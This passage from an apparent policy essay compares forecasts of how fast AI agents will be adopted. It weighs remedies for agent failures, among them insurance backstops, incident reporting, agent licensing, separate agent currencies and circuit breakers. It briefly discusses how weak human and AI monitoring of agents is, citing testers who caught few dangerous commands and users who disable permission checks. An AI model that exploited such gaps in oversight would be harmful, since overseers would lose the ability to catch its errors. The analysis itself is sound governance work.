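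AI may also help people check agents' work. Catalini and colleagues expect tools that summarise an agent's behaviour so that an expert can review it quickly, and simulators that train experts faster. They are much more worried about AI replacing the human checker. In their model, AI can do the checking at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but they assume that the agent and its AI checker share blind spots, so errors build up much faster than under human review.

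The model treats work as safe once people can afford to check it, which assumes too much of human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the software classifier stopped 89%. The verifiable share therefore overstates how much bad work human review would catch, and an AI checker with blind spots may still be better than a tired person.

#### The speed of adoption

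In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Electric power, for example, took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. If they are right, firms will mostly stay out of the runaway risk zone until they can check the agents' work.

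Both accounts fit what has happened so far. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect firms to start with work that is easy to check. The accounts differ on what firms will do once agents can cheaply do work that is hard to check. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use agents for this work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution, regulation and habit to hold them back.

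Most American businesses still use no AI, and many executives report delays over governance or compliance, but many Claude Code users let the agent run with permission checks off. Adoption may well be slow in hospitals and fast in software development, but hospitals can still end up relying on software that was written quickly.

Refusing all unchecked work has a cost too, because it slows adoption. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimates that a lack of insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over a decade by delaying AI. The estimate is rough at best, because the company got it by changing one score in an International Monetary Fund forecast, and it sells the insurance.

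### Comparing the remedies

#### Liability

As with smaller losses, liability works only when a court can trace the harm to a firm that can pay. With a shared fault, the court may be unable to trace the harm, and the firm responsible may be unable to pay. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the most advanced systems.

American nuclear law offers a way to handle losses too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. If AI companies had the same arrangement, the $10 billion loss from the shared fault would cost insurers $500 million and the industry $9.5 billion. Trout and colleagues think shared liability would also give AI companies a reason to police each other.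 They warn that a backstop can make firms careless, and cite evidence that the government's terrorism insurance programme, which they call a plain subsidy, has done so.

#### Public investment in checking

Governments could pay for the checks that no single firm has reason to buy, such as the $20,000 search for a fault in the agent that 100 shops use. Catalini and colleagues propose public test sets, registers of how decisions turned out, and grants for independent researchers who look for faults in widely used systems.

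They also want governments to fund simulators in which people can practise work that agents have taken over, as they do for pilots. Employers have little reason to pay for this practice, because a trained junior can leave for a competitor. In the earlier example, keeping the profession's experience at 800 units requires 80 units of practice a year. Juniors' remaining work supplies 40, so simulators would have to supply the other 40. But simulators can teach only what their designers already understand. Catalini and colleagues also argue that if a simulator could reproduce a job perfectly, an agent could learn the job from it too.

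#### Incident reporting

When many firms use the same faulty agent, the fault may look trivial to each of them. If 30 shops each find three duplicate refunds, each shop may blame a slow payment system. Only someone who sees all 90 refunds is likely to notice that the same agent made them.

Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe ones, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They doubt that voluntary reporting is enough, because firms won't readily admit near misses that could hurt their reputation. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. Under the EU's AI Act, much of the information in serious-incident reports will go only to regulators, so other deployers may not learn from it.

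Reports also depend on somebody noticing the error, so a reporting system needs audits to feed it.

#### Limits on agents and their markets

Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for work such as law or finance, and register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. They see a difficulty in holding owners responsible, because the law seldom does so for actions people couldn't foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee very little of what it will do. An alternative is to let agents be sued in their own name, as companies can be, but then an agent would need assets that a court could seize.

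Catalini and colleagues would tie the amount of agent work to how much of it firms can check:

largest amount of agent work = acceptable loss ÷ (share unchecked × share of unchecked work that is bad)

If a firm could accept a loss of $1 million, left 42% of its agents' work unchecked, and 5% of that unchecked work was bad, it could give agents about $48 million of work. If it halved the unchecked share, it could give them twice as much. Unlike a fixed cap, a limit set this way rewards firms for checking. But a firm would have to know how much of its unchecked work is bad, which it can learn only by checking a sample.

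Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider separating markets where agents trade with each other from the human economy. They call such a market a sandbox, and call it permeable if trouble inside can spread outside. They expect a large and highly permeable sandbox to emerge by accident unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it, so a flash crash among agents could do widespread damage.

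One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents. Suppose shopping agents pay each other in credits, and people can convert at most $1 million of credits into dollars each day. If a fault made the credits worthless, or let agents create unlimited credits, no more than $1 million a day could leave the market before somebody stepped in. The limit wouldn't protect people from losing the value of credits they already held, or from agents that had promised to deliver real goods.

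Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things for people. They stress that no single company can create the separation. A shop that accepts only agents from a protected market may lose customers to one that accepts any agent, so the separation needs common rules.

Trout and colleagues prefer automatic circuit breakers, which would slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Circuit breakers interfere less with ordinary business than a separate currency does, but someone has to define abnormal behavior in advance.

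The choice among these remedies depends partly on how quickly agents spread. Incident reporting is worth having either way, because it costs little if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption and would provide some of the earliest evidence if Catalini and colleagues are right. Separating agent markets is a much larger commitment, so governments can reasonably wait for signs that failures are spreading from one firm's agents to another's. They can't wait as long to build circuit breakers, because there would be no time to build them during a 15-minute crash.
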